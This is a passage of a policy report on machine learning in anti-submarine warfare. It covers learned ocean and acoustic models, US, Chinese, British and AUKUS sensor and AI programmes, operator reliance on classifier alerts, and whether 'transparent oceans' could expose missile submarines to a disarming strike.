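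These models are now competitive in accuracy. WenHai, a learned model that Chinese researchers published in 2025, predicted temperature and salinity profiles one to ten days ahead more accurately than a leading conventional system. In June 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Oceanology released LangYa 2.0, which also predicts typhoons, extreme rainfall and storm surges, according to Xinhua's *China launches 15th western Pacific expedition featuring LangYa sensing and forecasting framework* (2026). The institute plans to feed it live data from buoys and moorings. Better typhoon forecasts would greatly benefit civilians but would not necessarily improve sonar forecasts, which depend on temperatures at particular depths.

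Learned models still need good measurements. Their training data usually come from conventional models corrected with observations, so where observations are sparse, a learned model may reproduce the conventional model's mistakes. Global models also commonly use cells about 9 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent many of the small features that bend sound.

Engineers can also train a network to approximate an acoustic model. They run the acoustic model on many sound-speed profiles and seabeds, then train the network to predict the transmission loss from the same inputs. A planner comparing 100 sonar positions, in 36 directions, under 50 possible ocean forecasts would need 180,000 calculations. At one second each, they would take 50 hours, but a network that needed a thousandth of a second would finish in three minutes. Such a network could also help with reinforcement learning, where realistic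 sound calculations slow the simulation and limit how much the system can practice.

The average error of such a network can be misleading, because loss changes abruptly at the edge of a shadow zone. If the network put the edge 500 metres too far out and was wrong by 30 decibels only in that strip, its average error over a 50-kilometre path would be just 0.3 decibels, but a sonar operator relying on it could search in the wrong place.

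A network can also infer the properties of the seabed from received sound. Vardi, Bonnel and colleagues did this in 2024 with the recordings from the New England Mud Patch. This could reduce the need for sediment samples, although researchers need well-studied areas like this one to check that it works.

### Task Force Ocean

The US Navy set up Task Force Ocean in March 2017 to work with universities and companies on ocean science useful to the Navy, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Task Force Ocean*. In 2019 the office said it had selected more than 30 projects worth over $60 million in total over three years, or roughly $700,000 per project per year, Defense One reported. The projects would study how changes in the ocean affect sound and use machine learning to analyse large datasets. The office also planned to fund about 15 groups, mainly to develop better sensors, under a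 newer programme that supported Jaffe's plan to learn from submarine captains.

The research office later funded another initiative, which it expected to run from fiscal year 2021 to 2024. The clearest public result is a set of field experiments in the Atlantic. UC San Diego's *New England Seamounts Experiment (NESMA)* describes a pilot in May 2023 and a main experiment in August 2024, about 700 kilometres south-east of Cape Cod. The Gulf Stream flows past underwater mountains there, so both the water and the seabed make it hard to predict how sound will travel. A related cruise on the research ship *Roger Revelle* followed in October 2024, according to UC San Diego's *ONR TFO New England Seamounts Acoustics Experiment*.

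These experiments produced knowledge about sound in a difficult area but did not create a permanent surveillance network. By late 2024 the Navy was looking for cheaper ways to collect data elsewhere. The Office of Naval Research's *National Oceanographic Partnership Program (NOPP) FY2024 Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* invited proposals for low-cost, air-dropped floats that would measure temperature and salinity down to 400 metres.

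### Ocean of Things

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, tried a different approach, using cheap floats that drift on the surface. It released about 1,850 in the Gulf of Mexico in February 2022 and 1,750 in the North Atlantic a month later, according to DARPA's *Ocean of Things*. The floats measured temperature, waves and their own position, and collected data on passing ships, aircraft and marine mammals. They sent reports by satellite and were designed to sink after up to a year.

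DARPA published the environmental data from its floats. Better maps of surface currents can help rescuers find people lost at sea and help predict where an oil spill will spread, and surface temperatures can help scientists manage fisheries. For submarine hunting, the data's main weakness is that the floats stay on the surface and cannot measure the deeper temperatures that create ducts and shadow zones.

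The floats would also be widely spaced for detecting quiet submarines directly. Spread evenly over the Gulf of Mexico's 1.6 million square kilometres, 1,850 floats would be about 29 kilometres apart. In the Miyako Strait estimates, even a long towed array could detect a slow submarine only 1–6 kilometres away, and a small float has much less room for hydrophones.

DARPA's programme ended in 2022, but the Navy continued the work as Next Generation Ocean Data Ingest (NGODI), which the Office of Naval Research funded from 2023 to 2025. Each basketball-sized unit can carry sensors for underwater sound, radio signals and magnetic disturbances. The U.S. Navy (2025) reported that it had used them in five exercises and that they were particularly good at detecting and tracking vessels, but gave no detection rate for submerged submarines. It was then transferring the programme to the Naval Oceanographic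 Office and planning a batch of 10 to more than 100 updated units. It hoped to build thousands later, depending on funding.

### China's Transparent Ocean

China's effort is broader and combines survey ships, ocean sensors and plans for military surveillance. Around 2014 Wu Lixin, a scientist at Ocean University of China, proposed Transparent Ocean, a programme to monitor water conditions and movement through large areas of sea. The government of Shandong province quickly provided at least $85 million, according to a Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2026).

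The programme began in the South China Sea, where the university says its observation system now covers the deep basin. Chinese records also describe hundreds of sensors, buoys and underwater arrays east of Japan, east of the Philippines and around Guam, and another array in the Indian Ocean. Of the 42 research vessels Reuters tracked over more than five years, at least eight had mapped the seabed and another ten had carried equipment to do so.

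Much of this equipment measures the water rather than listening for submarines, but the measurements can still help a navy choose where to put hydrophones or how deep to send its submarines. In 2017 Shandong officials said the programme was meant to "ensure maritime defense and security" and compared it with a US military sensor network.

A separate plan announced in 2017 would put networks of sensors on the floors of the East and South China Seas. Optical cables would connect them to a centre in Shanghai, according to The War Zone's *South China Sea Underwater "Environmental" Sensor Net Could Track U.S. Subs*. USNI Blog's *No Transparent Ocean Quite Yet* (2017) puts the cost at 2 billion yuan, then about $290 million. *China's Undersea Warfare*, Kirchberger's 2023 testimony to a US congressional commission, puts the cost of China's wider surveillance network at more than 2 billion yuan and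 says it was still under construction.

China's "Blue Ocean Information Network" combines fixed and floating platforms, satellite-linked buoys, underwater vehicles and sonar arrays, according to *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (2026). Rear Admiral Brookes, who heads US naval intelligence, says the network gathers temperature, salinity and current data to improve sonar as well as to watch for submarines.

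The most ambitious version of Transparent Ocean has five layers, which Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, sets out:

- observatories and passive arrays on the seabed, connected by cable
- buoys that relay data by satellite, mobile network or sound
- ships and aircraft
- ocean-observing satellites
- an AI system, the "Deep Blue Brain", to combine the data

Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that the complete system is still being researched and prototyped, although some sensors are already in the water. He thinks a transparent ocean is unlikely even with AI, because communicating under water is difficult.

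According to UNITED24 Media's *China Builds Ocean-Wide Spy Network That Could Make US Submarines Visible*, the network's satellite layer, the Ocean Star Cluster, would use radar and lidar, which measures reflected laser light, to pick out areas of interest. Neither reaches far into seawater, so satellites can more reliably supply surface measurements for ocean forecasts than find submerged submarines.

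Chinese institutions say the wider sensor network already supplies real-time data, but some naval experts told Reuters they were cautious about this claim. Some uses don't need real-time data. A week-old temperature profile may not reveal today's surface duct, but it can still help train or correct a forecast model, and a seabed map can remain useful for years.

### Civilian data with military uses

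A research voyage can collect data useful to both scientists and navies. Xinhua reported that the research ship *Kexue* left Qingdao in July 2026 for about 40 days in the western Pacific, carrying scientists from more than ten institutions to study how currents and the region's warm water influence the climate. The temperature and salinity profiles they collect could also improve a sonar forecast. *Is Beijing preparing for submarine action with maritime survey east of Taiwan?* (Dominguez, 2026) reported the same month that US military experts considered a different Chinese survey "inherently dual-use".

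This overlap makes it hard to tell a ship's purpose from its instruments. Some of the surveys Reuters tracked covered fishing grounds or areas where China has rights to explore for minerals. But the vessels also worked near Guam, Hawaii and the approaches to the Malacca Strait, and nine naval experts who reviewed the findings concluded that the research had a military purpose too. Kirchberger notes that Chinese researchers openly discuss the overlap and that foreign scientists who work with them on climate may not know about it.

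China's civilian ships are also easier to count than American survey ships, because the United States typically surveys with military vessels, which may turn off their public tracking signals. The Reuters figures therefore show that China's effort is very large, but not which country knows more about the ocean.

### NATO's Digital Ocean

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the Digital Ocean Vision in October 2023. It aims to give the alliance a better picture of activity from the seabed to space by coordinating satellites, ships and uncrewed systems, many of which member states already own. It is mainly a framework for connecting these systems and sharing their data, so its announcement did not create a new sensor network. It also covers more than submarines, including the protection of cables and pipelines.

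### Why data are easier to collect near home

A state can run cables from its own coast to sensors on the nearby seabed. The cables provide power and carry far more data than an acoustic modem, and the state's ships can protect and repair them. The state can also measure the same waters in every season.

A navy has to collect data in an adversary's waters without much of this support. International law generally requires a coastal state's consent for scientific research within 200 nautical miles of its coast, although countries disagree about whether military surveys need it too. A submarine can secretly measure the water around it, but each profile covers only one place at one time. Sensors it leaves behind need batteries and a way to send back data, and the adversary may find and remove them.

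China's sensors around Guam show that a country can collect ocean data in peacetime even far from its own coast. Research ships can work on the high seas, and currents can carry drifting instruments across maritime boundaries. In a war, though, the ships that service distant moorings would be vulnerable, and the data could stop arriving when the navy most needed them.

The advantage is also greatest where geography restricts a submarine's route. Vice Admiral Richard Seif, who commands the US submarine force, argues in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific* (2026) that Chinese sensor networks would reduce the stealth of American submarines mainly near chokepoints and important approaches. He does not expect the whole ocean to become transparent, and notes that no one can verify from open sources how well any particular system works.

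Good ocean data help submarines hide and help hunters find them. A submarine can choose a favourable depth by knowing only the conditions around it, but a hunter needs data for everywhere the submarine might be. Measuring the 3 million square kilometres of the likely Russian bastions at points 10 kilometres apart would take 30,000 profiles, more than seven times the number of floats in the worldwide Argo fleet, and many would soon be out of date.

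## What has been tried at sea or put into service?

By late 2026, American and Australian crews had used machine learning on live sonobuoy data, and Britain expected to start an AI-supported surveillance service within months. Nobody has published how often these systems detect a submarine, at what distance or with how many false alarms. Most of the available figures come from manufacturers.

### Retraining a classifier in flight

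In July 2026, during the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii, two US Navy MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys and hunted what Lockheed Martin (2026) calls "an undersea threat". The company's SensorMAX program monitored the sound from the buoys and helped the crews identify targets. Lockheed Martin says the program lets a crew monitor up to eight buoys at once, twice as many as before.

When the buoys pick up a new target, operators label the recording, retrain the classifier on the ground and send a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Retraining takes less than five minutes, so the crew can receive the update during the same flight.

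This matters because classifiers lose accuracy on vessels and waters missing from their training data. If engineers had to take the recordings home and issue new software weeks later, the submarine would have left the area. The overlap between training and test recordings that inflated scores in the public ship-noise studies can be an advantage here. A helicopter crew wants to find the same submarine again an hour later, in the same water, so a classifier fitted to the details of one encounter may do well, though the same update could be useless against another submarine or in another season.

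Retraining also needs a correct label, so somebody must already have recognised the target. It should therefore help more with regaining a lost contact than with making the first one. If operators mislabelled a trawler or a decoy as a submarine, every aircraft that received the update would repeat the mistake. A network can also get worse at recognising old sounds as it learns new ones, so engineers need to test each update on stored recordings before sending it. Lockheed Martin's five-minute figure covers retraining, but it is unclear whether it includes such a test.

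The only published performance figure comes from an earlier trial against a standard training target. Lockheed Martin engineer Richard Whitfield told Fabey, in *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, that the company had expected the software to save about five minutes in initial detection and that it saved seven and a half. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres per hour travels 1.25 kilometres in seven and a half minutes. If crews normally needed 15 minutes, the saving would shrink the area the submarine could have reached from about 20 square kilometres to 5, which would make it much easier to place the next buoys.

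But the company did not give the normal time. Recognising a sound sooner after it reaches a buoy also doesn't mean the buoy can pick up sounds from farther away. Lockheed Martin says the exercise "proves" the system detects and tracks threats faster and more effectively than traditional methods. A convincing test would compare crews with and without the software on the same recordings, including long periods with no submarine, but the company has not released one. Whitfield considers SensorMAX ready for real operations, but Fabey reports that Navy officials are not discussing their immediate plans.

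### Shared algorithms on patrol aircraft

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are developing algorithms together under AUKUS, their security partnership. All three fly the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the United States had 120 of these aircraft, Australia 12 and the United Kingdom nine.

Even close allies are reluctant to share sonobuoy data, because the data can reveal what a country is able to hear, where its buoys are and which submarines it is following. A Pentagon official said in 2024 that the shared algorithm would let each partner process data from the others' buoys. Pooling data from three countries could ease the shortage of submarine recordings, and training on several kinds of buoy could teach a classifier to ignore differences in equipment.

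In late 2023, British algorithms processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time, according to Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. At the time, officials expected the joint algorithm to enter use in 2024. The partners tested successive versions against each other at the US Navy's Exercise Black Widow in March 2025, and an Australian P-8A first flew with the software that July at Exercise Talisman Sabre, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

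British aircraft are further behind. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the Royal Air Force had deployed AI on its P-8s, and the minister Luke Pollard replied that it planned to fly the algorithms "in the future", according to Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026). He added that Britain was already learning from "partner deployment". This suggests that at least one partner has gone further, but he did not say whether that deployment was in exercises or on routine patrols.

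The partners are also working on faster retraining. A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) refers to early versions of a "toolbox" they could use to train, retrain and share AI models. The Australian Department of Defence says the P-8A algorithms let forces locate and identify submarines more quickly than human operators could alone. The extra speed helps only if the results are about as reliable as the operators' own, and the department gives no error rates, times or description of the targets.

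### Britain's Atlantic Bastion

In December 2025, Britain launched Atlantic Bastion, a plan to connect warships, submarines, patrol aircraft and uncrewed vessels to find Russian submarines and protect undersea cables. It covers large parts of the North Atlantic and is not a bastion in the sense of a protected patrol area for SSBNs. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, published in June 2026, provides an additional £1.5 billion over four years.

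The plan also lists £20 million for "AI for underwater dominance", to help process the large volumes of data from underwater surveillance. Other programmes also include AI, so the total for AI is higher, but most of the money appears to be for vessels, sensors and the links between them. That makes sense, because extra sensors increase search coverage more reliably than better software does.

Companies have shown the navy a wide range of equipment. By the launch, 26 firms had submitted ideas for sensors and 20 were demonstrating early systems, according to the UK Defence Journal. The Royal Navy then spent four months assessing products already on sale, including seabed listening systems, uncrewed boats with towed arrays, drones carrying sonobuoys, and underwater gliders (Royal Navy, 2026). It called the demonstrations successful but did not publish scores or rank the systems.

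In an answer on 17 July 2026, the UK government said Atlantic Bastion was still in development and had no date for reaching full capability (UK Parliament, *Navy*, 2026). Two days earlier, it said it had not decided how many Type 92 underwater sensing vessels or Type 93 extra-large UUVs to buy (UK Parliament, *Submarines*, 2026).

One part, a network of autonomous systems called Atlantic Net, is moving faster. In November 2026 the government announced £90 million for drones, underwater sensors and AI, under a framework with the company Ocean Infinity Solutions. *Royal Navy gets £90M funding injection for drones, sensors and AI* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the money will establish the network, which is meant to give warships and Astute-class SSNs earlier warning of submarines. *UK takes further programme steps on 'Atlantic Bastion' ASW concept* (Willett, 2025) describes the arrangement as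 a service in which contractors own and operate the equipment under naval oversight.

Allison (2026) reported in *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months* that the head of the Royal Navy expects Atlantic Net to be operational within months. "Operational" could mean only that the contractor has begun to deliver data. Even a modest network could be useful, because a frigate warned that a submarine has passed a particular point doesn't have to search the whole ocean. The frigate would still have to find the submarine again and follow it.

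### Lura and the SG-1 Fathom gliders

Helsing, a German defence company, has built a system around the SG-1 Fathom, a two-metre, 60-kilogram underwater glider. Gliders sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and their wings turn some of that vertical movement into forward travel. Because they move this way instead of using a propeller, they are slow but quiet and use little energy. Helsing says hundreds could patrol together for up to three months (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones*).

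The gliders' software, Lura, uses what Helsing calls a large acoustic model, trained on underwater recordings. The company has made some impressive claims for it, which also appear in Fiorenza's *Helsing offers SG-1 Fathom underwater gliders to increase NATO's maritime situational awareness*.

| Helsing's claim | Details needed to judge it |
|---|---|
| Detects sounds 10 times quieter than other AI models can | Which models, and at what rate of false alarms |
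| Works up to 40 times faster than a human operator | Whether its answers are as accurate |
| Classifies with 90% accuracy | Which categories, and whether the test vessels were new to it |

If "10 times quieter" means a tenth of the sound power, the gain is 10 decibels, which would roughly triple detection range under spherical spreading. But Helsing compares Lura with unnamed AI models, so the figure doesn't measure how much a navy would gain over the sonar processing it already uses.

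Helsing and its partners tested several gliders together in July 2025 at a British military range off western Scotland, after simulations and trials in a loch. The company says Lura carried out autonomous surveillance even in noisy water, as reported in Naval News' *Helsing completes at-sea trials of integrated Fathom / Lura UUV capability*. Helsing did not disclose the target, the distances or the number of false alarms. One lesson from the trials was that the 3D-printed wings were too fragile for production models.

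In May 2025 Helsing expected to deploy the system within the year, but by September it was aiming to have gliders available in 2026. Janes reports that production has begun and that tests have continued off Britain and Western Australia. According to Naval Technology, the system is meant for the Royal Navy and two unnamed allied navies. None of the three appears to have publicly confirmed that the system is in operational service.

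Gliders are better suited to watching a line than to following a submarine. If each could detect a submarine within 2.5 kilometres, 200 of them spaced 5 kilometres apart could watch a line 1,000 kilometres long. With a detection range of 1 kilometre, the same number would cover only 400 kilometres. The shorter range may be more realistic for a slow, quiet submarine, judging by the Miyako Strait estimates for towed arrays.

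The gliders surface to send their data, which delays the warning. Six hours after a detection, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres per hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres. A glider could surface as soon as it detected something, but false alarms would then bring it up repeatedly and interrupt its listening.

### Late vehicles and small batteries

Larger vehicles could carry bigger arrays and batteries, but they have been hard to build. Boeing's Orca, an extra-large UUV for the US Navy, is about 26 metres long with its payload section. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2026 that repeated setbacks had delayed it by around five years, according to O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*. The delay shows that software cannot be deployed on a large UUV until the vehicle itself is reliable. It was not a failure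 of machine learning for ASW, since the Navy first wanted the Orca mainly for laying mines.

Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told O'Connor that the United States has no major operational programme for large UUVs, but that this could change quickly. The Navy and a Pentagon innovation office chose the company Anduril in March 2026 to build another extra-large vehicle. DARPA is also developing one, the Manta Ray, but O'Connor reports that it should take a decade to become operational.

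Jones sees the long journey across the Atlantic or Pacific as a basic problem because it uses space, energy and computing power that the vehicle needs for its mission. On a small vehicle, the computer alone can use too much energy. A 60-kilogram glider with 20 kilograms of batteries, storing 200 watt-hours per kilogram, would have 4,000 watt-hours in total. A processor that drew 10 watts continuously would drain them in under 17 days. To last three months, the whole glider would have to average less than 2 watts. Designers can save energy by running a simple detector all the time and waking a larger network only when it picks up something interesting, but the larger network will then never process sounds that the simple detector misses.

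Communication with UUVs is improving for simple instructions. The Australian Department of Defence says the AUKUS partners and Japan used acoustic signals to give tasks to a large UUV during Talisman Sabre in 2025. A short command such as "search area 4" needs very little data. Sending back the vehicle's sound recordings is much harder, so the vehicle has to decide more for itself what to report.

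### What China has fielded

China has much of the necessary hardware. Its patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, it has sensors on the seabed, and it displayed two extra-large UUVs, the HSU100 and AJX002, at a parade in September 2025. O'Connor describes satellite images of a ship under construction in Shanghai that analysts think could launch and recover UUVs.

The hardware's capabilities are much less clear. Jones says there is "no real way to know" whether the UUVs are operational or a form of misdirection. The best-known Chinese claim about AI in ASW, the 95% success rate that Meng Hao's team reported, came from a simulation. There is no solid public evidence that a Chinese navy unit routinely uses a learned system to find submarines, but China probably wouldn't publish such evidence if it existed.

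### What operators need

Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who oversees responsible AI for an Australian air force innovation unit, described the P-8A software as "a helper, not a decider". But if operators check only the sounds it flags, the software effectively determines which sounds they ignore.

Suppose an operator and a program each detect 70% of submarines, and their mistakes are independent. If the operator examines all the data and either one can raise the alarm, they detect 91%. If the operator sees only the program's alerts and correctly confirms 70% of the real ones, they detect 49%, though with fewer false alarms. An operator monitoring eight buoys instead of four has less time to examine all the data, so a heavier workload can lead a crew to rely more on the program's alerts.

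The false alarm rate determines how much of the extra capacity operators can use. If each buoy produced a false alert every ten minutes, eight buoys would produce 48 an hour. At one minute each, checking them would take up most of an operator's time.

Operators also need calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the alerts a program rates at 90% should be correct. A program that is well calibrated in an exercise can be badly wrong on patrol. If a program flags 90% of submarines and 10% of other contacts, 90% of its alerts will be correct in an exercise where half the contacts are submarines, but only about 8% will be correct on a patrol where one contact in 100 is a submarine. A display that still showed "90%" would encourage the crew to trust it too much at first. After a run of false alarms, they might start to ignore it, even when it was right.

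A program's explanations can help if operators can check them. The program could mark the tones that led to its answer on the display analysts already use, or play the most similar stored recording. The operator could then notice, for example, that the supposed submarine's tones match those of a nearby fishing boat. A statement that the sound "resembles a submarine" gives the operator nothing to check and may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

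Rapid retraining makes it harder for a crew to keep track of a program's weaknesses. A crew may learn over several flights that a program tends to confuse trawlers with submarines and adjust for it. A mid-flight update could remove that weakness or introduce a new one, so the crew needs to know what has changed and how the new version performed on old recordings.

Evidence on how people work with such tools comes mainly from laboratories. In experiments published in 2017, the psychologist Shayne Loft and colleagues had volunteers manage tracks on a simulated submarine display. When software continuously gathered and analysed information for them, the volunteers performed better and their workload fell, but they became less aware of the overall situation and did worse at a related task that the software did not support. The volunteers were not trained crews listening for faint sounds at sea,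 and none of the navies in the recent trials appears to have published comparable measurements of its own operators.

### Inferring performance from the outside

A public demonstration is good evidence that equipment works together outside the laboratory, but weak evidence of reliability, partly because companies and navies choose which trials to publicise and exercises are short. If a system detected its target in all of eight runs, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 69%, since a system with that rate would succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. False alarm rates take even longer to measure. To be 95% confident that a system averages no more than one false alarm every 100 hours, testers would need about 300 hours without any, or 100 three-hour flights.

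Procurement announcements show what governments will pay for, and a large order is harder to fake than a trial. An order for thousands of gliders, with money for replacements and staff, would suggest that a navy had privately seen good results. Britain has not decided how many of its larger UUVs to buy, which suggests that it has not yet seen such results with them.

Navies have reason to hide both breakthroughs and failures, so it is hard to draw conclusions from their silence. Their spending on their own submarines gives a further clue. In the plan that funds Atlantic Bastion, Britain also budgets £47 billion over four years for submarines, including four new Dreadnought-class SSBNs, and says it will begin to define their successor. Jobs, alliances and past commitments also influence such decisions, but a government that expected submarines to become easy to find would have a strong reason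 to reconsider building them. The plan also lists defending the nuclear deterrent among the purposes of Britain's future autonomous fleet.

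## Could machine learning expose missile submarines to a disarming strike?

Machine learning probably won't expose a large fleet of missile submarines to a disarming strike within the next two decades. Such a strike would have to destroy nearly every missile submarine the fleet has at sea almost at once, and the published gains from machine learning are far too small to make that possible. Fleets that keep only one submarine on patrol are more exposed. Forecasts for the 2050s depend mostly on judgement.

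### What a disarming strike needs

SSBNs in port are comparatively easy targets because they are visible to satellites. To disarm the other side, an attacker must also find every submerged submarine, track each one well enough to aim a weapon, maintain those tracks until it has found them all, and then hit them all before any can launch. If it sinks them one at a time over several weeks, the other side may notice and retaliate with the rest.

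One surviving submarine may be enough for that. An American Ohio-class SSBN can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads. The table shows how the number of submarines affects the chance of tracking all of them at a given moment, assuming that success in tracking one doesn't affect the chance of tracking another.

| Chance of holding each SSBN | One at sea | Five at sea | Ten at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
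| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The assumption that submarines would be found independently of one another is important, because a new sensor that worked against one submarine of a class would probably work against the others. A breakthrough could therefore expose a whole fleet at once. The debate over "transparent oceans", the claim that new sensors and computing will make it routine to find submerged submarines, is largely about whether such a breakthrough is coming.

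### The Australian forecast for the 2050s

There are good reasons to look beyond current sonar. Submarines that enter service in the 2030s will still be at sea in the 2050s, and few people in 1990 could have predicted today's computing. A submarine also has to evade every method of detection at once, because a single method that works is enough to find it.

In *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) tried to turn such reasoning into probabilities. They held a two-day workshop and settled on ten issues, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors and counter-detection (a submarine's methods of staying hidden). Each issue had two possible outcomes, each initially assigned a 50% probability.

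The researchers then judged how likely each development was to lead to another. For example, they gave a 75% chance that autonomous vehicles could form a dense network of sensors if underwater communication improved enough, and a 90% chance that the oceans would become transparent if a state built such a network. They also drew 29 observations from 16 publications and rated the reliability of each publication. A program called Intelfuze combined everything using subjective logic, a form of probability that also tracks how certain each estimate is.

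| Scenario | Chance of transparent oceans by the 2050s | Certainty of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All issues included | 80% | 79% |
| Searcher has no geographical advantage | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in counter-detection | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

Progress in hiding lowered the probability only from 88% to 80%, so Bradbury and colleagues concluded that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". But the model's structure makes this result likely, because nine of its ten issues favour detection and only one concerns hiding.

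In the model, each advance is also a separate reason to expect the next, but a working network would need good sensors, vehicles, batteries, communication and integration at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be only 33%.

The evidence is also thin. Two think-tank reports supplied 13 of the 29 observations. The researchers used a paper on detecting sharks from DNA in seawater to support a 90% chance that new sensors will detect the next generation of quiet submarines. Williams (2020), one of the team, calls the model "inherently subjective" in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* and expects its structure and probabilities to change. Williams considers this openness a strength, and it does let readers see which judgements produced the answer. The 80% therefore summarises what one group of specialists believed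 in 2019.

Their definition of transparency is also weaker than what an attacker needs. They call an ocean transparent if its sensors are fine-grained enough to detect large objects such as submarines, but they did not estimate the chance of tracking a whole fleet at once.

### AI and the fusion of many sensors

In 2025, Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, gave a much earlier date, arguing that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. In his account, fleets of cheap uncrewed vessels would carry sonar and magnetic sensors, satellites would detect disturbances on the surface, and fibre-optic cables on the seabed would also serve as microphones. AI would continuously combine the data and learn where submarines tend to go.

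Parts of this picture have support. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters already have enough good sensors and struggle mainly to sort the data. Stupples says the US Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human intervention. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and tracks in real time during anti-submarine drills near Vladivostok in August 2025.

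Combining sensors can make detection much more reliable. In the earlier example of a detector in a mostly empty sea, one alarm meant only about a 1% chance of a submarine, but three independent alarms meant about 99%. Different kinds of sensor are more likely to make independent errors than one sonar listening repeatedly. For example, a whale that sounds like a submarine could set off the same sonar each time, but it has no steel hull for a magnetic sensor to detect.

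However, fusion requires all the sensors to observe the same patch of ocean at about the same time. If a sonar reaches 10 kilometres and a magnetic sensor reaches one, the magnetic sensor covers only 1% of the sonar's area, so someone has to send it to the contact. Fusion therefore helps more with confirming a suspected submarine than with finding one.

The comparison with radar also understates the difference in range. A radar that detected aircraft 300 kilometres away in every direction would cover about 283,000 square kilometres, so 11 could cover 3 million if their coverage didn't overlap. A sonar with a range of 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres, so covering the same area would take more than 9,500 sonars. Stupples calls the vision technically ambitious and expects submarines to respond by going deeper, slowing down and using decoys. He gives no detection ranges or numbers of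 sensors for the full network, so his date is hard to test.

### Magnetic sensors, lasers and radar

Much of the case for transparency depends on sensors that do not use sound. Sanchez found that none of those he examined would meaningfully improve SSBN detection, and the reasons are physical.

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which aircraft can detect from about a kilometre away. Stupples says quantum magnetometers, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure very weak fields, could in theory extend that range to tens of kilometres. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres per hour with a 30-kilometre detection range would sweep 24,000 square kilometres an hour, compared with about 200 for a slow attack submarine.

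But the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 30 kilometres it is 27,000 times weaker than at one kilometre. Greater sensitivity alone does not solve this, because a more sensitive instrument also picks up more of the natural variation from rocks, waves and the upper atmosphere. Stefanick points out that greater sensitivity also makes deception easier. An instrument that could detect a submarine at 10 kilometres would respond just as strongly to a decoy a kilometre away with a thousandth of the submarine's magnetic strength. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* likewise concludes that quantum sensors will not make SSBNs vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence.

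Other fields are even less promising. Studies that Stefanick cites suggest that a submarine's electric field becomes indistinguishable from natural noise within tens of metres. Gravity measurements are little help because a submerged submarine weighs about the same as the water it displaces, and large sand waves on the seabed also affect the readings.

Lidar works better in clear, shallow water. Bradbury and colleagues mention Chinese research on satellite lidar that could find submarines as deep as 500 metres. Even if clear seawater removed only 3% of the light per metre, about five millionths would remain after travelling down 200 metres and back. From 500 metres, less than one part in ten trillion would remain, even before counting losses from light that misses the submarine or scatters away from the satellite.

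Power is another obstacle. Stefanick estimates that a satellite moving at 7 kilometres per second would need to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second to hit a 10-metre-wide submarine three times as it passed over. At one joule per pulse, this would take 2 kilowatts of laser light, but would search a strip only 10 metres wide. A strip 10 kilometres wide would take 2 megawatts. Clouds also block the laser, and they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait on average, depending on the season.

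Synthetic-aperture radar combines echoes gathered along a satellite's path into a detailed image. It works through cloud but cannot penetrate far into seawater. However, a submarine's wake sometimes reaches the surface and changes the pattern of waves. In Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection fell dramatically when the submarine was deep or slow, or the wind was strong. An SSBN on patrol can stay both deep and slow, and Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably search the open ocean for such a submarine.

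Undersea cables are a more plausible addition. Distributed acoustic sensing sends light along an optical fibre and measures how passing vibrations stretch it. Stupples suggests that one transoceanic cable could act as an enormous hydrophone. If a 6,000-kilometre cable could detect a submarine within 5 kilometres on either side, it would monitor 60,000 square kilometres, or 0.2% of an ocean of 30 million square kilometres. The cable could still detect when a submarine crossed it, which would matter much more in a narrow exit than in mid-ocean.

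### Connecting the sensors

Even good sensors have to share their data before AI can combine it. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), a report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, accepts that the AI revolution is real but argues that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, Jones and Victor think underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks that connect many sensors and weapons, so they expect stealth to matter more than connectivity.

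Jones told O'Connor that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much" anyone can communicate with a distant UUV. A radio signal crosses 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, while sound in water takes more than a minute. Acoustic modems also transmit very little data, and the submarine may detect their signals.

This argument is strongest against a swarm of underwater vehicles in an enemy's waters, and weaker against seabed arrays with cables to shore or surface vessels that use satellites. Stupples's network relies heavily on surface vessels, and Stefanick agrees that these are less constrained in power and communication. But surface vessels are easier to see, and an SSBN's owner could sink or seize them in a defended bastion.

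### A campaign against five submarines

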